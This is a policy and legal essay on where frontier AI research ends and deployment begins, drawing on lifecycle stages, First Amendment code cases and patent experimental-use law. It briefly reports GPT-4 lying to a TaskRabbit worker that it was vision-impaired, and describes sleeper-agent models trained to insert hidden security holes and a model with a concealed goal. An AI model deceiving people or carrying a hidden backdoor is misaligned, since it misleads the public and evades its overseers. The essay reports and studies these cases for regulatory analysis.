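# Where frontier AI research ends and deployment begins, and who should police that line

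## How a frontier model gets from training to public use

Laws on new technology commonly separate research from deployment, meaning the use or sale of what the research produces, and many put lighter duties on research. Rules for artificial intelligence mostly follow this pattern. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) reviewed measures that American and European lawmakers had enacted or proposed by the end of 2025 and found that these measures concentrate on systems that reach outside users.

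Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The company or institution that trains one is its developer. Developers now often use a new model for weeks or months before the public can, including to work on their own code and on the next model. Several serious incidents have happened during tests, before any release. Knowing what happens to a model, and in what order, helps show where a line between research and deployment might fall, though the stages overlap and developers do not all follow the same sequence.

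### Inside the developer

The first stage is pretraining, in which a program processes a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Only the developer's engineers can reach the model at this point, and it normally has no tools and no connection to anything outside the run. The developer can stop the run or delete the result and lose only money and time.

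Developers can predict some of a model's performance before training ends. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately forecast the model's final prediction error shortly after training began. It trained much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their errors, where L is the error, C is the computation used, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the error that more computation does not remove. The company also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of programming problems, but wrote that certain capabilities remain hard to predict. Regulators applying a rule at the start of training would therefore know the size of the run but rather little about what the finished model could do.

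During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at intermediate points. Each is a model that somebody could run. If training goes wrong, engineers can discard a checkpoint and resume from an earlier one, but anyone who had stolen a copy would still have it. A single public name therefore covers many versions, and it is not obvious on which day "the model" came into existence.

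Post-training then turns a predictor of text into something closer to an assistant. For GPT-4, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs from best to worst. Engineers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its scores as rewards in further training of the first. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after post-training, so the model had most of its exam ability before it learned to refuse. The developer can repeat or reverse post-training, and according to Kwon and Casper, companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, for their own research.

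Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves. Few people can use the model yet, but it can now act on other computer systems. To test whether it can write software or break into a network, testers have to let it run code and sometimes connect it to the internet. From this stage on, withdrawing the model does not take back messages it has already sent to strangers.

Internal use, which many papers call internal deployment, is use of the model only within the organisation that developed it, including to build later models. The model can have broad access that a customer's chatbot would not have. Kwon and Casper list permission to read a company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Staff can also rewrite the model's instructions or connect it to other AI systems. A company can switch an internal model off quickly, but the model's work is harder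 to undo because code it wrote may already be running in other systems and data it produced may have been used to train a successor.

Some models never leave this stage. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expected that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that a growing number might stay there for their whole working life. By August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed one such model, called Model 2, which its staff used for programming, data generation and research. According to Crónica Viva's *Anthropic usa a nivel interno un modelo desconocido superior a Mythos 5* (2026), the company rated it somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had no plans to release it. In early 2026, Anthropic reviewed another model, Claude Mythos Preview, before using it internally, but the think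 tank IST pointed out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the review lasted 24 hours and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the internal use that followed.

### Access from outside

External release, in its broadest sense, is making a model available to anyone outside the developer, in any form. That includes the outside testers whom developers bring in to look for dangers, although few people would call that a release. These testers usually get API access, which means they send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor the traffic and cut it off. The testers decide which tools to attach, so they partly control what the model can access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 this way. It made its observations on 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic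 released the model on 9 November. Outside testing is not always tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of the companies' launch dates.

In many cases, the developer next gives limited access to chosen partners, people from a waiting list, or applicants with a particular need. It can do this for one version of a model while opening another to everybody. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

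With general access, anyone can use the model through an app or, usually for a fee, through the API. Customers connect it to their own files, code and websites, so its reach depends on millions of decisions that the developer does not make. The developer still keeps the weights on its servers and can add filters. When Anthropic opened the earlier Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that automatically pass higher-risk requests to a weaker model. The developer can also close access. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US government export-control directive.

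Publishing open weights removes that option. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, connect it to whatever they choose and train it further, including to remove its refusals. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, warns that after an open release the original developers effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build.

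### GPT-4, from August 2022 to July 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced its release roughly seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The company said it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Some safety tests had begun before then, on earlier checkpoints of the model.

In August 2022 OpenAI also started recruiting outside experts to attack and probe the model, eventually more than fifty of them, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk. They tested GPT-4-early, which followed instructions but had minimal safety training, and precursors of GPT-4-launch, the version prepared for the public. One tester was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. It tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC did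 this work well before release, could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and never had the final version, which had a longer working memory and solved some problems better. OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement of GPT-4-launch would require tests on the final version, with fine-tuning.

Members of the public were using an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI ran its internal adversarial test of GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, although OpenAI had tested similar versions earlier. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reports that Microsoft confirmed on 15 March that the preview of its new Bing search chatbot had run on the early version for the previous five weeks. The preview therefore began in early February, about a month before the test.

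On 14 March, OpenAI opened GPT-4's text input to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and, through a waiting list, to API customers. It gave image input to a single partner. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its own staff had been using GPT-4 in support, sales, content moderation and programming, but did not say when this began. All paying API customers got access only in July 2023, which Gulf News' *OpenAI is also making the GPT-3.5 Turbo, DALL·E and Whisper APIs* reported as general availability.

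GPT-4's deployment date could arguably be early February, 14 March or July. If internal use counts as deployment, the date is earlier than all three, and OpenAI did not publish it.

### Triggers and research exemptions

The date matters because a legal duty starts with a trigger, the event or fact that brings it into force. Earning more than a set amount in a year, for example, can trigger a duty to file a tax return. For a frontier model, the trigger might be training above a certain size, internal use, or external release, and each would start the developer's duty at a different point in the sequence above.

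A research exemption frees an activity from a duty because it counts as research, even when the event that triggers the duty has occurred. Often the exemption rests on a purpose test, which classifies an activity by why someone does it, regardless of what it involves or whom it exposes to risk. Kwon and Casper, for example, read the EU's AI Act as exempting only systems specifically developed and deployed for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.

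A law can have much the same effect as a research exemption if its enforcement starts late. Kwon and Casper cite the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US federal bill that would be enforced only when a developer releases a system externally. Under such a rule, anything a company does with a model before release escapes enforcement, whether or not it is research.

### Four contrasts in one phrase

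People use "research versus deployment" to mean at least four different distinctions. The first is purpose, whether the work aims at knowledge or profit. The second is the actor, typically a university or a company. The third is stage, before or after release. The fourth is exposure, whether the activity stays contained or can affect people and systems outside. A university chemist working in a closed lab with no product in view is doing research by all four, so in that case there is little reason to tell them apart.

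Even careful classifications mix access with purpose. Partnership on AI sorts releases into closed development, research release, restricted API or hosted access, and open access. Most of these categories depend on who can access the model and how. A "research release", though, depends largely on its aim, which is to demonstrate a concept or let others build on it. It might reach a handful of colleagues or anyone on the internet.

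One of ARC's tests on GPT-4 shows that the contrasts between research and deployment do not always hold. ARC gave the model a debit card holding $250 and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model's task was to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker opened the account and began helping with the puzzles at login, then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 generated a reply that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker sent the next solution, but the login failed, apparently because the puzzle had timed out. *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC's later account, adds that a researcher did the browsing by hand and at one point, when the model was stuck, inserted a hint to go back to the worker. With that much human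 help, the test is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do alone, but it did expose a real worker to a false answer from the model.

The test was research in its purpose, because ARC was trying to measure a danger, and in its stage, because OpenAI had not yet released the model. It is harder to classify by who ran it, since a nonprofit tested a company's model as part of that company's preparations for launch. Its exposure was not that of contained research, because it ran on a live website and deceived a member of the public. Whether a law that exempted research would have covered the test depends on which of these distinctions its drafters had in mind.

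Lawmakers who want developers to test, secure or report on a frontier model have to base the duty on some fact about the model or its use. It is an open question whether purpose, actor, stage or exposure can serve as that basis.

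## Why laws exempt research

Legislators who exempt research usually rely on one or more of five premises: that free societies protect inquiry, that research exposes few people to harm, that society gains because researchers share their results, that research teams are too small to afford compliance, and that safety research needs deliberately flawed models, which strict rules could forbid.

Each premise supports a different exemption. One based on cost would cover small organisations, including those that sell products, while one based on exposure would cover contained work by anyone. The research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU's AI Act is instead based on purpose.

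### Freedom of inquiry

Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The article names no type of institution, so scientists at companies can arguably invoke it, not only those at universities. Article 52 allows lawmakers to restrict Charter rights, but only by law, and only if they preserve the essence of the right and go no further than a legitimate aim requires. A duty to keep a dangerous model on a secure server would probably pass that test more easily than a ban on studying it.

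The US Constitution has no equivalent clause on science. American defenders of free research rely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and on two court cases about encryption software. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable text of the program. Federal rules treated posting such code online as an export and required a licence for it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment.

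The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. No deadline applied once an application reached the President, and no court could review the final decision.

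The judges called their holding narrow and added that much software is surely not expressive. Snuffle was also a favourable example for Bernstein, because the code he submitted lacked a component and could not encrypt anything by itself. Judge Nelson, dissenting, considered encryption code "more like conduct than speech", since most people want it to scramble their messages, not to read it. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The opinion has no legal force, although other courts still cite it.

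The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption were constitutional.

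Both professors wanted to publish code. The difference between publishing code and running it matters under the newest appellate decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerned a company that distributes computer files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only when the specific use a law restricts communicates ideas. Judges must look at the code's form, its purpose, and who is communicating with whom. The court also cited *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech.

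Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed. In its petition for Supreme Court review, the company argues that the appeals courts are now split over when code counts as speech (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, and the petition is still pending (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

On this reasoning, a scientist has a strong claim to publish a paper about training a model, or the readable code for doing it, but a much weaker claim to launch the training run. Wanting to learn something from an act does not make the act speech. The Third Circuit borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very effective way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to do it.

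### Whether a model is itself speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer and lecturer at Columbia Law School, offers a broader defence that does not depend on readable code. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) distinguishes the algorithms that run a language model, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data encoding a statistical picture of the training text. That text is speech, and people choose what goes into it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms and on a huge scale. Paradis concludes that curating a model deserves the same protection.

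Laws aimed at the size, development or spread of language models would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A duty that began when a training run passed a certain size would face this test from the start.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He points out that weights are lists of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, and that people use them to make a computer do something, rarely to communicate with each other. He accepts that academic research and readable source code are different, and that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all.

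Paradis answers that nobody can read the etched surface of a CD-ROM either, and that raw electronic data does not lose protection because a machine has to decode it. This is a good reply to the claim that speech must be legible, but it is less effective against the claim that use matters. The Third Circuit's later decision depends on use, which supports Rozenshtein, although the court did not consider model weights.

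Even if Paradis is entirely right, the argument would not justify treating research more lightly than products, because it protects a company's commercial model and a professor's experimental one equally. It also would not end regulation, since Paradis accepts that governments can still target hazardous uses and that some national security laws have survived strict scrutiny.

A related dispute is whether the First Amendment protects what models write. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that without protection for outputs, the government could dictate what models can and must say. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them. The answer matters a great deal for rules about a chatbot's opinions, but much less for a duty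 to secure weights or contain a test.

### How many people research exposes

A lighter rule makes sense for an experiment that can hurt hardly anyone outside the laboratory. Pretraining usually fits this description, whoever does it, apart from the risk that somebody steals the weights. A student who studies a small model on an isolated computer puts even fewer people at risk.

The premise that research doesn't affect people outside the lab weakens once a model can act. GPT-4 deceived only one stranger, a TaskRabbit worker, during a test, but more serious incidents have since happened during tests. A developer's internal use of a model can also affect outsiders, through the code the model writes.

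The purpose of an experiment is a poor guide to how much risk it exposes people to. Two researchers can run the same experiment for the same reason, one on an isolated machine and the other with internet access and working passwords. A lawmaker who favors the exemption because research carries low exposure should therefore exempt contained work, whether or not it counts as research.

### Who sees the results

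Society tolerates some risk from science partly because scientists publish, which lets others check and build on their work. Companies now build most frontier AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Academia produced one alone and five with industry, and others produced the remaining two. The counts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or citations, so they don't cover all AI research.

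Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford report.

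Companies also write fewer of the most influential papers than they used to. Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six among those of 2024, though the later figure may still change as citations accumulate. Academia wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and industry wrote 11.5%.

Companies still share some of their work, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025, after API access. Open weights let outsiders study a finished model, though not necessarily how its developer made it. The public also benefits from using good products, but lawmakers do not usually exempt cars or medicines from safety rules on that ground.

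### Who can bear the cost

A professor with two students and a small grant cannot hire a compliance department, but the companies that train frontier models can. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone produced 42 notable models, and Quartz put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion.

Training costs keep most universities out of this work. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most computationally demanding models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Stanford HAI reports that training the largest models in its data, such as Grok 3, drew more than 100 megawatts of power. A developer that can pay for such a run can also pay to test the resulting model and secure its weights.

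Small organisations still work in the field, however. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, built by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Heavy paperwork could stop such projects. An exemption for small developers would prevent that without also exempting the research division of a very large company.

### Models built to misbehave

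Safety researchers sometimes need a model with a known fault to tell whether a method for finding or removing faults works. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of it taught the models to hide the fault better. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it, and three did.

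A law that banned running any model that fails a safety test would outlaw both experiments. It would also outlaw companies' "helpful-only" versions, which can reveal what a model could do without its refusals. Researchers can do much of this work on small models, but not all of it. In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

This premise applies best to frontier AI, but it supports only a limited exemption. Researchers need to be exempt from any rule that every model must be safe, but not from rules on containing, securing or reporting a dangerous one. If anything, a team that has deliberately trained a model to sabotage code has more reason than most to secure it.

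### Three kinds of researcher

The same premises give quite different results for a university laboratory, a company's safety team and a company training its next product.

| Premise | University laboratory | Company safety team | Company training its next product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free inquiry | Strong for publishing, weaker for running models | The same | The same, but it publishes little of its method |
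| Few people exposed | Usually true | True if the team contains its tests | True of isolated pretraining, often false of internal use |
| Shared results | Usually true | True of what the company lets it publish | Mostly false |
| Cannot bear the cost | True | False at a large company | False at the frontier, true of some small firms |
| Needs flawed models | True, often with small ones | True, including at full scale | True only of copies made for testing |

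If a legislature exempted universities and safety teams but regulated product teams, somebody would have to decide which work counts as research. A safety team and a product team may work on the same weights in the same week, and a safety finding may improve the product.

A powerful argument for a broad exemption is that requiring approval can deter scientists from doing or publishing research. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority in the Ninth Circuit, objected above all to giving officials unlimited discretion over who could publish science. The court had evidence that some people in cryptography were already censoring themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. An AI regulator who had to approve each project as genuine research could have a similar effect, and nobody would know which experiments scientists had decided not to propose. A broad exemption avoids this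 by removing the need for approval.

The same opinion suggests another way to avoid it. The judges contrasted the export licence with a general law requiring building permits. A newspaper cannot attack such a law as censorship just because a city might misuse it to obstruct a printing plant. A rule requiring everyone who runs a highly capable model to contain its tests and protect its weights is closer to a building code than to a licence to publish, although Paradis would object that it singles out language models. The rule would apply to all three kinds of researcher, and no official would need to judge whether their work was science.

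## Experimental use as a defence in patent law

American judges have been deciding what counts as research in patent disputes for more than two hundred years. A patent lets an inventor, for a limited time, stop others from making, using or selling the invention. Someone sued for infringement can sometimes argue that they were only experimenting, which lawyers call the experimental use defence. The defence exempts research depending on its purpose, and it has narrowed as research has become more commercial.

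### Justice Story's exception

The defence comes from remarks by Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who also heard cases in Massachusetts. *Whittemore et al. v. Cutter* (1813) concerned a machine for making cards, the wire-toothed brushes used to comb cotton and wool. At the first trial, the judge told the jury that an infringer must intend to use the invention for profit. Story defended that instruction, writing that the legislature could never have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments", or to find out whether it worked as described. "Philosophical" then meant roughly what "scientific" means now.

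Story repeated the point in *Sawin et al. v. Guild*, which the same court decided in October 1813. Making a patented machine was an offence if the maker had "an intent to use for profit", but not if the maker only wanted to experiment or to check the accuracy of the patent's description. He explained that an infringer must intend to deprive the owner of the rewards of the discovery.

Neither case involved an experiment. Sawin sued a deputy sheriff for seizing and selling the materials of three nail-cutting machines to pay their owners' debt. The defendant in *Whittemore* never claimed to be experimenting, as the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* pointed out in 2003. At the second trial, the jury found that he had made the machine but not that he had used it. Story had told the jurors that making the machine without using it deserved only nominal damages,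 but they awarded $350.

Story's remarks linked the experimenter's purpose to the owner's loss, since someone who builds a machine out of curiosity about how it works takes no customers from the inventor. By 1861 a New York court called it "well-settled" that an experiment purely for curiosity or amusement did not infringe. William Robinson's 1890 treatise reasoned that an act infringes only if it affects the owner's financial interests. On that view, experiments to adapt an invention to the experimenter's own business did infringe. Purpose was a reasonable guide to harm here because people without a commercial aim rarely compete with the patent's owner.

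### Tests for drug approval

The Federal Circuit's *Roche Products Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co* (1984) concerned real experiments planned by a company. Bolar, which made generic drugs, wanted to sell a copy of Roche's sleeping pill Dalmane after Roche's patent expired on 17 January 1984. Approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take more than two years, so in mid-1983 Bolar obtained five kilograms of the active ingredient to make into capsules. It planned to test the capsules' stability, how they dissolved and how much of the drug reached the blood. Roche sued before the tests began.

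The trial court ruled for Bolar, calling the use trivial and experimental. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed. Bolar had argued that its tests were "true scientific inquiries". The judges accepted that Bolar might be performing experiments, but held that it was doing so solely for business reasons. They relied on *Pitcairn v. United States* (1976), a case about helicopters that the US government had built with patented rotors. That case held that tests in keeping with the tester's "legitimate business" are infringements. The small quantity Bolar used did not excuse the infringement, because the economic effect on both companies was large.

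A pharmacologist who dissolved the same capsules out of curiosity would probably have been safe. The ruling also let patent owners keep competitors out of the market for perhaps two years after a patent expired, while the competitors ran their tests. The court said that only Congress could change this.

Congress did so later in 1984, with the Hatch-Waxman Act. The provision, reproduced in the World Intellectual Property Organization's *35 USC § 271(e)*, lets a company use somebody else's invention without permission, but "solely for uses reasonably related to" producing and submitting the data that federal drug laws require. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. The same section makes it an infringement to apply for approval to sell a copy before the patent expires. The patent owner can therefore sue over the application, which has a definite date, while the tests that led to it remain lawful.

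*Merck v. Integra* concerned how early in the search for a drug the safe harbour begins. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Preclinical Use of Patented Inventions in Drug Research* (2005) describes the case. David Cheresh, at the nonprofit Scripps Research Institute, had found a way to stop the growth of new blood vessels, which tumours need in order to spread. Merck KGaA, a German company, funded his work and supplied a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, covered by another company's patent. After Cheresh reversed tumour growth in chicken embryos in 1994, Merck paid for tests on the peptide and two variants to find the best candidate for human trials. The patent's owner, Integra, sued, and a jury awarded it $15 million. The Federal Circuit agreed that Merck had infringed, because it considered the work general biomedical research in which the FDA had no interest.

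In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. It held that the safe harbour can cover work done before human trials, including experiments that a company never submits to the FDA and research on drugs that fail. The company needs a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may produce a particular effect through a particular biological process. The research must also be appropriate to include in an FDA application if it succeeds. The Court left basic research, done without a particular drug in view, outside the safe harbour.

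The safe harbour therefore protects companies close to a product but not the scientists furthest from one, because Congress's aim was to get generic drugs to patients sooner. Although the provision contains the word "solely", judges look mainly at how an activity relates to regulatory approval. A digest by the law firm Klarquist describes a March 2024 Federal Circuit decision about an employee who brought two sample products to a medical conference, where the company was recruiting doctors for clinical trials. The samples never left the employee's bag. By two votes to one, the court applied the safe harbour regardless of why the company had imported them.

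### A university's legitimate business

Basic research still depended on Story's exception, which the Federal Circuit had already narrowed in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, owned two patents on equipment for free electron lasers. He moved his laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989 and directed it until Duke removed him in 1997. He resigned the next year and sued after Duke kept using some of the equipment.

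The trial court accepted that the defence covered uses "solely for research, academic or experimental purposes". It cited Duke's patent policy, which described the university as dedicated to teaching, research and the expansion of knowledge. It also required Madey to show that Duke's use was not experimental.

The appeals court first held that Duke, as the party claiming the defence, had to prove it. The court then compared the trial court's wording with its own precedents, which protected only acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry", a category far narrower than academic research.

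Relying on *Pitcairn*, where the defendant had been a government, the court held that conduct in keeping with an institution's legitimate business falls outside the defence "regardless of commercial implications". Duke therefore could not bring itself within the defence merely by arguing that, unlike Bolar, it had no commercial purpose. A university's business includes educating students and staff. A project with no commercial application still serves that business, and may also raise the university's status and attract grants, students and professors. The trial court had therefore given too much weight to Duke's nonprofit status. The court added in a footnote that Duke earned substantial revenue by licensing its own patents. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply the narrower test.

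On this reasoning, a hobbyist has a stronger claim to the defence than a physics department. In *Madey v. Duke University*, a commentary in a Berkeley law journal, Cai concluded that the court had practically eliminated the defence for academic research. The Department of Justice read the decision more narrowly when it advised the Supreme Court not to hear Duke's appeal. It argued that the trial court still had to examine each use of the lasers, and that a rule putting research institutions at a special disadvantage would be "anomalous and untenable". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

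The government's brief was more persuasive about Duke's preferred line between commercial and non-commercial use. It called the distinction "hardly clear-cut", since universities received 264 patents in 1979 and 2,436 in 1997, and by 2003 were earning more than a billion dollars a year from them. It also noted that a broad exemption could ruin the market for inventions whose main customers are researchers. A 1990 bill would have exempted research in general, except on inventions made primarily for research, but Congress did not pass it.

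The two courts in *Madey* applied versions of the same purpose test to the same lasers and got opposite results. A frontier AI developer could face similar uncertainty under a research exemption with a purpose test, such as the "sole purpose" wording in the EU's AI Act. Researching and building models is the developer's business, so almost nothing it did would pass the appeals court's test. If judges instead used the trial court's looser wording and ignored commercial motives, much of its work before a release could count as research.

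### What scientists did about patents

After *Madey*, scientists had reason to check for patents before each project. *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005), a report to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, describes a survey on such questions from late 2004, two years after the decision. According to the abstract reproduced in Pollock's *View from the Bench*, the survey covered 1,125 academic researchers at universities, nonprofits and government laboratories, and a second group of 563. The Scientist reported that only 5% of academic bench scientists regularly checked for patents on work related to their research.

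In an article for *Science*, the survey team of Walsh, Cho and Cohen also examined whether scientists received the research materials they requested from other scientists. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Scientific competition lowered the odds of receiving the materials (coefficient −0.058, standard error 0.029), and requests involving drugs were also less likely to succeed. A patent on the material made no detectable difference (coefficient 0.005, standard error 0.007).

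These results come from one field and from scientists' own accounts, but they suggest that the legal rule had little influence on daily work. Patent owners had reasons to tolerate infringement. Inside Higher Ed reported that companies wanted good relations with universities and feared bad publicity. In the same article, Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, said one strategy among researchers was to ignore patents, on the theory that basic research would not make them liable.

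This might reassure a legislator, since a badly drawn line did less damage than critics feared, but it is less encouraging for a safety rule that requires researchers to classify their own work. Most of the scientists in the survey did not regularly check whether a patent restricted their research, and in practice refusals to share samples hindered them more than patents did. A large AI company has lawyers who can check, but someone outside the company would still need a way to find out if they got it wrong.

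### Research on a thing and research with it

Section 60(5)(b) of the UK Patents Act 1977 exempts an act "done for experimental purposes relating to the subject-matter of the invention", and German law has an almost identical clause. Because the experiment must relate to the invention's subject-matter, the exemption covers research on an invention, which tries to learn something about it, but not research with an invention, which uses it as a tool to learn about something else. A physicist can measure the pulses of a patented laser to understand how it works, but a chemist who uses the laser to study a sample needs the owner's permission.

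The American defence once had a similar element. Story gave the example of someone who builds a machine to see whether it performs as described. *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (Saunders 2003) still described testing whether a device works as claimed as a typical protected use. Under the European approach, a court in *Madey* would have focused on what Duke's scientists were doing with the lasers, but the record did not include those details.

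The British clause still requires an experimental purpose, which the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985). Stauffer wanted to continue trials of a weedkiller that competed with Monsanto's patented product. The court accepted that an experiment can have a commercial aim. The defence covers trials to discover something unknown, test a hypothesis, or learn whether a product that works in one soil or climate will work in another. It does not cover trials to convince a customer or regulator that the product performs as its maker says.

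Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in two cases called *Klinische Versuche*, or "clinical trials". In 1995, it allowed trials that looked for new medical uses of a patented protein, interferon gamma, even though the company running them had commercial motives. In 1997, it allowed trials of another protein, erythropoietin, that would supply data for drug approval. The court excluded experiments that have no bearing on the invention, are larger than their purpose justifies, or are meant to disrupt the patent owner's sales.

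British and German judges thus interpreted nearly identical wording differently when deciding on regulatory trials. UK law moved closer to the German position in 2014, when an amendment declared that work done to assess medicines counts as experimental. As in the United States after *Roche*, legislators had to settle the status of tests that regulators require.

### A model under study and a model at work

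The European distinction separates two activities that frontier AI companies both call research. Auditors who search a model for a hidden goal, or testers who measure whether it can break into a network, are doing research on the model. Anthropic's staff are doing research with Model 2 when they use it for programming and data generation. A model that writes code for its successor plays the same role as the chemist's laser, because the company is mainly trying to learn about and build the successor.

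An outsider can check what a company does with a model's code more easily than the company's motives. Engineers who score the code and then delete it were probably studying the model, but if they put the code into the system that trains the next model, they were using it, even if they also learned something. A company might still record every success and failure while its model writes training code all day, and describe the whole operation as an evaluation of the model's research skills. German patent law's limit on the scale of experiments could address this, since measuring those skills normally takes a set of test tasks, and a company's entire output of code goes far beyond that.

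Tests run for a regulator would still be hard to classify. A developer that evaluates a model because the law requires results before release is gathering information to satisfy someone else. The reasoning in *Monsanto* would exclude much of this testing from the exemption, but the reasoning in the second German case would include it. An AI statute that adopted the distinction would need to specify whether the exemption covers such testing.

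The distinction between studying a model and using it as a tool also does not measure danger. ARC's TaskRabbit test was research on GPT-4, and the model's output deceived a stranger. A model that tidies old code on an isolated computer is being used as a tool, but it may affect nobody outside the building. If a law is meant to protect outsiders, studying the model would be a poor reason to waive containment rules.

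### Private rights and public danger

Patent cases are an imperfect guide to safety law because the defence limits a private owner's rights rather than protecting the public from danger. The loss in a patent case is usually money, and a court can put a figure on it. After the Federal Circuit questioned the jury's award to Integra, the trial court reduced it to $6.375 million, based on a royalty of $1.5 million a year. An owner can also sell a licence in advance or decide not to sue a university, but the people an escaped model might harm can do neither and may not know that the model exists.

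Story could also treat a profit motive as a rough sign of harm to the patent owner. But a model that breaks into a hospital's computers during a test does the same damage whether its developer wanted a scientific paper or a product.

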